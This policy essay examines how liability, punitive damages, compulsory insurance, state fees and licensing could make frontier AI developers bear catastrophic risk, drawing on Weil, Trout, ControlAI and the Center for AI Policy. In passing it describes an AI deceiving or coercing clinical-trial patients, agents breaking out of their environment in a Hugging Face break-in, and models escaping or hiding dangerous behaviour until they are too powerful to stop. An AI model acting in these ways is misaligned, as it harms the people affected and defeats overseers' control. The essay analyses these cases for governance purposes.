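Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise within negligence law. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort in a person, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A tougher version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. The compromise would address much of the institute's complaint about evidence, and developers would still benefit from taking care. It would do less for the families of the 120 people killed by the pathogen, because a model that helps a murderer may have done exactly what its user asked. Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough by itself, and also calls for officials or independent experts with the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed.

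## Harms larger than a company can pay for

A court cannot collect more in damages than a company and its insurers can pay. Let p be the probability that a model causes a disaster, H the harm in money, and W the most that the developer and its insurers could pay. The developer's expected payment is p × min(H, W), where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two. If H is no more than W, the expected payment equals the expected harm. If H is more than W, the expected payment stays at p × W, however large the harm is.

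Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of killing a million people and that its developer can pay at most $500 billion in damages. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which puts the harm at $10 trillion. That is a plausible scale for a pandemic, since Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The expected harm is then $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $5 billion. It would lose money by spending $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 billion in expected harm to the public.

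The limit also affects which precautions save the developer money. Halving the chance of the disaster would save it $2.5 billion in expected payments. A measure that kept the deaths to 100,000 if the disaster happened would save it nothing, because $1 trillion is still twice what it can pay. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

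Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compared the leading companies' finances with a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it. Several start-ups probably could not, because their value lay mostly in algorithms and in staff who could leave. OpenAI's position depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

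Cristian Trout had earlier treated companies' limited ability to pay as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. That is a good reason to expect little from ordinary insurance for the richest developers. In the example above, another $20 billion of cover would raise the expected payment only from $5 billion to $5.2 billion. But Trout's doubt does not show that the limit is harmless when the possible damage is $10 trillion.

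### Weil's punitive damages formula

Since nobody can collect full damages after such a disaster, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting them earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts would do this through *punitive damages*, which they award beyond compensation to punish or deter. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, cannot recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer would pay ordinary damages for their illness, plus punitive damages for the risk it took, when it released the system, that the same kind of misbehaviour would do far more harm.

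Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could make it pay for, either because the sum is too large or because no court would be left. It is the probability of each such disaster times its size, added up.
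- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm from the same conduct that courts could compensate. CP/CT is therefore the plaintiff's share.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the expected injury would also halve the risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

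Suppose the system in the drug trial had, at release, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths, so at $10 million a life, N is $1 billion. One patient's compensation is $1 million out of an expected $20 million, so CP/CT is 5%. Deceiving patients is closely related to the behaviour that might cause a disaster, so EP is 0.4, compared with an average (EA) of 0.2, and EP/EA is 2. The patient's punitive damages are $1 billion × 5% × 2, or $100 million.

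If the small harms turn out as expected, the awards add up to N, so the developer pays $1 billion for taking a $1 billion risk, even though the disaster never happened. The total is N because the plaintiffs' shares of the harm (CP/CT) add up to 100%, and the EP/EA term only changes how the money is divided, as long as EA is an average weighted by the amount of harm. The patient with 5% of the harm receives 10% of N, or $100 million. The other plaintiffs, whose injuries must on the whole be slightly less related to the disaster than average, divide the remaining $900 million.

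### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

N is the hardest term to estimate. A jury would set it after hearing experts for both sides, based on what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have expected at the time of training or release. Weil suggests estimating it from tests of the model. For each route to a disaster, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so. If those chances are 10% and 0.1% for a disaster costing $10 trillion, that route adds $1 billion to N. The total is a minimum, because evaluators will not think of every route.

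Small differences in the estimated probability of human extinction can change N by billions or trillions of dollars. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so a one in a million chance of extinction makes N $80 billion. An expert who thinks the chance is one in 100 million would put N at $800 million, and one who thinks it is one in 10,000 would put N at $8 trillion.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering with little guidance. He says individual awards need not be accurate, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average, and errors in both directions would cancel out. This is right as long as the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $160 billion,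 and the developer has $100 billion. The average award is correct, but the average payment is only $50 billion.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that developers would learn little from awards this unpredictable about which risks to reduce, and that some might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Under current law, courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was merely careless, or was liable without fault, would not owe them. A legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards well above nine times the compensation would survive. The patient's award is 100 times the compensation. If courts held every plaintiff to nine times, the drug trial cases would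 yield $180 million of the $1 billion. To justify larger awards, Weil would have to persuade judges to compare the award with the harm the developer risked instead of the harm it caused.

#### If no smaller accident comes first

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the remedy fails for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. Under the formula, if there is only a 1% chance of any accident that could lead to a lawsuit, the awards after that accident would have to total $100 billion for the developer to pay $1 billion on average. Many developers could not pay that much. Weil suggests that courts could in practice estimate CT from the harm actually done. The awards would then total $1 billion if the accident happened, so the developer would expect to pay just $10 million. The pause movement's worst case, a system that behaves well until it is too powerful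 to stop, would produce no lawsuits.

Another worry is that developers would suppress small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil designed the formula to prevent this. If the developer in the drug trial example halved the expected small harms but not the large risk, each remaining plaintiff's share would double and the punitive total would stay at $1 billion. The developer would save only $10 million in compensation, whereas halving the large risk would save it $500 million. But a developer that eliminated small accidents entirely would owe nothing, even if the large risk stayed the same. A developer could also conceal an accident or settle quietly. A patient with a claim to $100 million would not settle for $1 million, but might well accept $50 million and sign a confidentiality agreement.

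### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) shows that his proposal still includes this, alongside strict liability and punitive damages. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that thought a model too dangerous could refuse to cover it or charge a very high premium, which would give managers who underestimate the danger a reason to reconsider before any accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks such managers may be common, because the companies that move fastest are likely the ones that underestimate the risk most.

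Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A liability insurer pays only what the law would have made its customer pay, so without liability the insurer has no risk to price.

Insurers have limits too. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and Trout estimates that a company can combine several policies to get at most $20 billion in coverage. The American property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, a ninth of the $10 trillion disaster. An insurer with a $20 billion policy on that model would expect to pay $200 million. Like the developer, it would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Insurance could still help if the precautions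 that prevent a $20 billion accident also make larger ones less likely. Trout relies on that connection, as Weil does in the formula.

Insurance scholars have long disagreed about whether insurers make the companies they cover safer. The most encouraging evidence comes from nuclear power. Trout describes how nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants. Trout also describes how the industry's own safety institute, which members of its mutual insurer must join, once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by sending warnings that had been ignored to the board and the regulator. In other industries, insurers have cut prices to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information.

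Trout therefore wants to require insurance only for catastrophes. One specialist insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and a developer could not satisfy the rule by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but other rules would sell more policies than one limited to catastrophes and a single mutual.

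Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the separate objection that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if they value the extra safety less than the increase in what they pay to insure against injury. This objection probably matters more for everyday injuries than for a disaster that ordinary policies would not cover.

#### What insurers cover in 2026

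*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the pairs on which insurers had taken a visible position, 53% were covered, 20% were excluded, and for the rest it was unclear whether an older policy would pay. These figures come largely from marketing material and public filings, so the contracts themselves may cover less. The threats most often covered include copyright infringement, leaked data and false statements by chatbots.

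Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader one. Specialist AI policies have low limits. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers $50 million, a twentieth of the property damage that would count as a catastrophe under the ARCH Act. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails and many policyholders claim at once. Insurers can usually pay a large claim because most customers do not have one in the same year, but they cannot rely on this when many customers use the same model.

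Catastrophes are even less likely to be covered. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A law requiring catastrophe insurance would therefore have to create most of the market for it.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor owners accept all liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release they must give up most legal defences. In return, Congress limited what they could owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe these layers:

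| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All owners, after the accident, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above roughly $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

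The private layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait almost seven years for all the money. Congress has extended the scheme to 2065. No accident has yet required money from the pool. Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the United States, cost the insurers about $71 million from 1979 onward. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

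*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a structure for AI similar to the nuclear liability scheme, with the government covering losses above what the industry can bear. In exchange, the government could demand better security, more transparency and a share of the premiums. The paper describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme, but the Price-Anderson Act only commits Congress to consider further help and names no source of money. If a nuclear accident caused losses larger than the industry's pool, victims would depend on Congress to approve further compensation.

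The industry pool is the most useful part of the nuclear liability system to copy, because each reactor owner loses money if another has an accident. But AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise $3 billion, which the largest could afford.

Copying the nuclear limit on liability would weaken deterrence. With a limit of $16.3 billion, the developer in the first example would expect to pay $163 million instead of $5 billion. Congress wanted utilities to build reactors, and the limit helped persuade them. Trout proposes a limit well above what developers could pay, but argues that a limit much above $200 billion would make them do less work without making them more careful. Pause campaigners would count less work as a benefit, but such payments might not stop development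 altogether.

Oxford Law Blogs describes a scheme in which all frontier developers would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay. Under the ARCH Act, only developers that contributed to the model share the liability. If a catastrophe caused $10 trillion in damage and five companies could each pay $500 billion, the broader scheme would let victims collect $2.5 trillion. It would also give each company a reason to watch the others, though a careful developer might reasonably object that a rival's model could bankrupt it.

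### The state as insurer of last resort

Only a government could cover the rest, and it could charge for doing so. Trout proposes that developers above a compute threshold pay the state a fee for each training run, based on the expected cost of disasters that no insurer can cover. In the first example, the fee would be 1% of the $9.5 trillion that the developer couldn't pay, or $95 billion. Together with the $5 billion it already expects to pay, the developer would face the full expected harm of $100 billion. It would pay the fee in advance, so the scheme would work even if no smaller accident happened. For extinction, the fee would be a tax rather than insurance, since no government would be left to pay claims.

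The fee will change behaviour only if it reflects the risk. Trout criticises the indemnity fees that nuclear plants paid, because the government based them on maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee. Trout's AI fee could have the same flaw, because it would be based on training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. Unless the fee also depended on each developer's precautions, the surest way to lower it would be to train a smaller model.

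To estimate the probabilities, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents as a group predicted. Answering honestly is each expert's best strategy if most of the others do the same. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own estimates when it sets that company's fee. The method's main weakness here is that honest experts can all be wrong about an event that has never happened.

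*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public to pay for losses while companies keep the profits, and could encourage companies to take more risks. Trout replies that the public already carries this risk, because no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. This is a good argument for charging companies a fee for this backing, but the fee could still be set too low, since an industry with good lobbyists would push for that.

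### What is missing from the ARCH Act

The ARCH Act contains none of these remedies. It does not require developers to carry insurance, and it gives courts no formula for punitive damages. The Future of Life Institute introduces the bill by warning of harm that no victim, insurer or company using the model could absorb. The bill makes developers liable for that harm but does not ensure that they can pay for it.

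If each death is valued at $10 million, a developer that can pay $500 billion would face liability that rises from 100 deaths to 50,000 and then stops rising. For a start-up that can pay $5 billion, it would stop rising at 500 deaths. The start-up's investors might be far richer, but the Future of Life Institute's bill exempts passive investors, so victims could not use it to collect from them. The bill would therefore deter poorer developers less, even if their models were just as dangerous.

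Weil's formula depends on lawsuits over small accidents, and the bill excludes almost all of them, including the drug trial cases and the Hugging Face break-in. To add the formula, a legislature would need to allow the new punitive damages in cases with far fewer than 100 deaths, or put them in a separate law.

An insurance requirement would be easier to draft once the legislature had corrected the clause that appears to void developers' liability insurance. Even then, a developer required to carry as little as $1 billion of catastrophe cover might find no insurer willing to sell it in the 2026 market.

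## How a licence to train or release a model would work

Liability lets the developer decide whether to train a model, even if it has to buy insurance first, whereas licensing gives that decision to an official. ControlAI's brief on a new regulator sets out the licences, thresholds and penalties in a few pages. *Model Legislation* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, is a full federal bill that supplies many of the details missing from the brief.

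Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a rented data centre and wants to sell access to the finished model.

### When a developer has to apply

ControlAI proposes three licences. A developer would need a *training licence* if its training run exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The owner of a data centre would need a *compute licence* if the site can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone building a product on the finished model would need an *application licence*. The regulator would grant it automatically if the product adds no significant capability, but ControlAI does not say who would judge that.

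About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, since each does roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. About 45 of the newer B200 chips would reach it, and a single standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips exceeds it. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise, about 11 B200s would be enough. ControlAI does not specify which arithmetic to use, so the same machines could be above or below the threshold depending on how an inspector counted.

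A cluster at the compute threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Chips in real training runs operate at perhaps 40% of their full speed, so it would take about eight years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take three days. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s, which is 32 times the compute threshold. The low compute threshold makes it harder to split a big run among small data centres, but it also covers university and company clusters that could never train a frontier model by themselves. An example in *Keep the Future Human* uses 10^20 FLOP/s, a thousand times higher, but that limit applies to running a model.

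ControlAI's proposal includes no separate licence for releasing a model. A developer that sells access to its own model might need an application licence, if a chatbot counts as an application. Otherwise, the main check on release is a ban on deploying any system without a convincing argument that it is safe.

The Center for AI Policy's bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*, a post on the blog thezvi.

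| Tier | Systems covered | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | 10^24 FLOP or more, without the features of a higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or a system at or near the frontier | Separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment |
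| Extremely high concern | The agency had 12 months to define these | The agency had 30 months to set rules for deployment |

The 10^26 FLOP run would probably fall in the third tier. The owner of the data centre would need the hardware permit, and the developer would need the other three.

### What the developer has to show

To get the training licence ControlAI proposes, a developer would submit detailed plans for reducing risk. The plans must match what companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit and include a procedure for shutting down a system whose risk is unacceptable. ControlAI's American version of the brief keeps the same threshold and takes existing industrial safety boards as its model. Neither version gives a standard for judging whether a plan would work.

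The harder requirements are in ControlAI's list of prohibitions, which apply even below the compute thresholds:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- "unbounded" AI, meaning a system without a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that it will not use its dangerous capabilities;
- AI that can escape its environment, or that reaches outside systems and networks to a degree the regulator considers unsafe;
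- AI that improves or develops other AI systems.

Because the second prohibition covers development as well as deployment, the developer needs a safety case before training starts, for a model that does not yet exist. The Center for AI Policy therefore required applicants for a training permit to state the maximum capabilities they intended, explain why those were safe, and predict how the capabilities would develop. Applicants also needed a plan in case the prediction was wrong, including a possible full halt and a report to the government. This seems better than asking for a general assurance of safety, because officials can check a prediction against monthly test results, while a general assurance may not be shown to be false until something goes wrong.

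The ban on superintelligence includes no test for recognising it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed change to a British cybersecurity bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do on its own, such as compromising national security and escaping human oversight. A specialised hacking system might meet most of that definition without surpassing people at general tasks, while a brilliant but well-contained research assistant might surpass people at those tasks without meeting most of the definition. A regulator would have to choose whether to judge systems by the abilities the amendment lists or by their general performance.

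The third and fourth prohibitions would affect ordinary products and engineering. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly broke out of their environment, but a coding assistant that downloads software also reaches an outside network, and the regulator would have to decide how much of this is safe. As for AI that improves AI, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes frontier developers as eager to automate large parts of their research, and notes that OpenAI trains its reasoning models with large amounts of synthetic data. A model that writes training data for another model is arguably improving it. ControlAI would have to define the ban on AI improving AI much more narrowly or accept that it covers much of what developers now do every day.

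### The decision

ControlAI sets no deadline for a decision and does not say what happens if the regulator never replies. If a developer had reserved 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 60-day wait with the chips idle would cost $288 million. The developer would apply earlier or use the chips for something else, but only if it could guess how long the decision would take.

Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, a panel of three randomly chosen officials, called AI Judges, would decide on each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The panel could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for changes. Applicants with systems for specialised tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

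The panel would score each application, partly on the applicant's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, and partly on its resources and reputation. Mowshowitz supported much of the bill but disliked the scoring, because a company could spend a fortune preparing a training run without knowing what score it needed, and officials could use "reputation" to refuse newcomers or people the government disliked. The alternative is fixed rules, but he recognized that a determined company can satisfy those while defeating their purpose. Making the essential safeguards compulsory and scoring only the rest would be one way to reduce both problems. The bill as drafted contains nothing obvious to stop a good score on insurance from making up for a weak plan to prevent the model from escaping.

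Open-weight models were hard to reconcile with the bill's permit requirements. To get a deployment permit, a developer had to explain how it would trace the system's use, prevent dangerous modifications and shut the system down if necessary. No developer can do these things once strangers have copies of the weights. By Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model would get no credit on five of the eight considerations. The bill nevertheless required officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbade automatic refusals, so the panels would have had to find their own reasons for any approval, which the bill's criteria seemed to rule out.

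### Monitoring, renewal, revocation and appeal

ControlAI wants models to be safe "before, during, and after development" but does not set a schedule for reports or inspections, or say whether a licence expires. The Center for AI Policy tied each permit to particular hardware, a particular model or set of weights, or a particular group of users, and required a new application after any substantial change. Requiring a new application makes sense when a model's capabilities have grown. But a training permit covered only the features the applicant had declared, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether adding a button to a chatbot's menu would count as a new feature.

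ControlAI's brief would let the regulator revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges if the developer broke one of the brief's prohibitions. The British version omits this provision, although a safety board could order a shutdown under both versions. Neither version gives the penalty for breaking an ordinary licence condition, such as a requirement to guard the model's weights properly. Deletion would also do little about an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

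Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, training a model after the agency had refused a permit was a felony that carried 10 to 25 years in prison, while training one without applying was a misdemeanour with a maximum of about a year. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore have risked a lighter sentence by training without applying. The bill also provided emergency powers to suspend permits, seize weights or halt all AI development. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that these powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Mowshowitz read the bill as letting the president declare an emergency for up to a year before Congress had to approve an extension.

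ControlAI's briefs don't include an appeal process. Under the Center's bill, applicants could go to an appeal board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal law gives defendants extra chances to avoid punishing the innocent, its worst mistake, whereas an AI regulator's worst mistake would be to approve a catastrophe. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that the bill also gave a second official legal standing to challenge the head of the agency for not being cautious enough, which partly answers the objection.

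The bill made no progress in Congress. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, a forum post from the week the bill was published, quotes a report that the bill had no sponsors there. In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a narrower successor, which exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would examine a system, and a federal office would review their findings before issuing a permit to deploy it. The Center has since closed for lack of funding.

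### Licensing the developer, the run or the release

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides the work on a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would get a licence for its data centre, OpenAI would get one to train there, and OpenAI would apply again when the model was ready for customers. Nuclear regulators already do something similar, approving a reactor's construction and operation separately.

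Officials have the best evidence when they license a model's release, because they can test the finished product. They can refuse a model that helps with bioweapons, or allow access through the developer's servers but not publication of the weights. But by then a spy may have stolen the weights, or the model may have escaped. A release licence also doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses its best model to trade in financial markets. A company might also let a misaligned model build its successor or monitor the company's security systems without releasing it.

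A training licence covers models that have not been released. The models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were experimental, so a release licence would not have applied to them, but a training licence could have required a secure test environment and an outside check of it. The weakness of a training licence is that the regulator has to approve the run before anyone knows what it will produce, and approval at the start is of little use if a dangerous ability appears halfway through. The licence needs conditions that apply throughout the run, such as tests at fixed points and a duty to stop if such an ability appears.

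Some risks do not come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a laboratory's security, or a rival country might steal a new training method and build its own model with it. A weak model that knows dangerous biology might become much more useful to an attacker when combined with a more capable model that lacks that knowledge. To address these risks, a regulator would license the *developer*, as bank regulators license banks, and make the licence depend on security, staff vetting and internal controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, while a failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound product risky overnight.

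A developer licence cannot replace licences for training and release. A well-run company can still train a model that behaves unexpectedly, and refusing its developer licence over one bad model would stop its safe work as well. ControlAI describes its scheme as licensing developers, but its main licence applies to the training run. The most complete scheme would license the company for its general conduct and then require approval for its largest runs and for release, though an office that does not yet exist would have to handle all these approvals.

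### Compute as a measure of danger

A compute threshold works only as long as models become more capable mainly through more training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this stopped being a good assumption in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. o1 did better when it had more time to think, and the computation it spends thinking does not count towards a training threshold because it happens after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed later the same month. A developer could also run dozens of small models together, and each would be exempt.

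Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose they reduce the operations needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, which is below even the Center for AI Policy's lowest threshold. Ordinary companies would by then be training models above 10^25 that were far from the frontier. The licence requirement would cover many models that did not need it and miss some that did.

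The operations are also hard to count. The developer of the 10^26 FLOP model might have used another model to write its training data, restarted the run twice after crashes, and abandoned an experiment that did not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these belong in the total. If a model keeps learning from its users, it is also unclear whether its training ever ends. A developer near the threshold would choose the answers that kept it below. Legislators can settle some of this in advance. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, counts the original run plus any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

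Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems and see the number as a first filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny and having a procedure for updating it. ControlAI's proposal adds benchmarks of general intelligence and lets its board revise the thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's proposal required a review every September, although Mowshowitz noticed that officials had to ask only whether the thresholds were adequate, not whether they were still necessary.

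Benchmarks measure ability more directly than compute does, but using them to trigger licensing discourages developers from testing for danger, as liability can. The Center for AI Policy proposed making it a crime to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score, but this would not apply to a company that simply tested less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers based on how much they spend. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, ordinary officials can understand it, and small firms are clearly exempt. The rules would apply to all of a covered company's work, including small models and models for internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say whether those rules should include a licence.

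AI research spending is a better trigger for a developer licence than compute is. But it would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply, perhaps by copying a published method, and accountants would have to separate AI research from everything else a large technology company does. A legislature could cover any developer that met either the spending or the compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention combined triggers based on total research spending or on spending on compute. Regulators would still need to measure models to identify which runs require a training licence.

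### Tests, staff and work that moves abroad

Officials can refuse to license a dangerous model only if they can tell that it is dangerous. In January 2024, Smith described the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy, with leading developers discovering new abilities and safety problems after release. Smith proposed making licences depend on repeated tests during training, before release and afterwards, and funding better evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the problem remained in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, which required evaluations for severe risks and outside audits but did not state the prerequisites for them.

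The law has to provide for the years before better tests exist. If a licence requires a developer to pass the available tests, the regulator may approve a model whose danger they do not detect. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, weak tests become a reason to refuse the licence. ControlAI's demand for a safety case is closer to requiring proof of safety. Its reliance on the Seoul commitments is closer to requiring a pass on the available tests, because companies wrote many of their own plans under those commitments.

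Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or at universities. Smith considered putting a licensing office in the American Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy, the latter partly because its national laboratories have scientists and supercomputers. The Center for AI Policy preferred a new agency that could pay well above normal government rates. But its bill barred senior officials from owning AI shares or having worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. The ban protects their independence but excludes many of the people best able to do the job, and Mowshowitz thought it might be too harsh.

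ControlAI would give legal powers to the existing AI safety institutes rather than build new regulators from nothing. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in the British parliament asked for much the same. The institute's staff would already know how to test models. Their independence is less certain, because ControlAI's British brief calls the regulator independent but puts it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. A minister who had promised new data centres might not welcome the refusal of a licence if it left them unused.

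A developer refused a licence in one country might train its model in another. The first country could still ban the developer from selling the model there, but could not easily stop people downloading weights published abroad. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would address this by putting the compute threshold in an international agreement. The example in *Keep the Future Human* would instead use American influence, covering companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. This would reach many foreign developers for as long as they needed the American market or American chips.

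An international scheme would also have to work in countries where no regulator is independent of the government. In China, officials can expect pressure from national leaders who want an AI industry and from local leaders who want a successful company in their city. Nuclear oversight is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese sites alongside national bodies that belong to Party-led ministries, so the system relies more on technical competence and outside checks than on the independence of national regulators.

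### Challenges in American courts

When the Center for AI Policy published its bill, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A *prior restraint* is a rule that stops people from speaking until the government allows it, and American courts are very suspicious of such rules. Mark and Scher (2025) examine the question in detail in *Governing AI R&D* and think a licensing law could survive a constitutional challenge. Scher works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but the paper is frank about the obstacles.

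The first issue is whether a model is speech. In the 1990s case *Bernstein*, a mathematician challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts protected the program because people could read and discuss it, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that nobody can read as an argument. *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

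If judges did treat a model as speech, a licensing law would normally need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

ControlAI's scheme does badly on this list. It has no deadline or appeal, and its safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Center for AI Policy's bill does better because it sets a 60-day limit and gives access to the courts, although its scoring system could fail the first requirement. The last safeguard conflicts most seriously with the pause movement, whose central demand is that the developer must prove safety.

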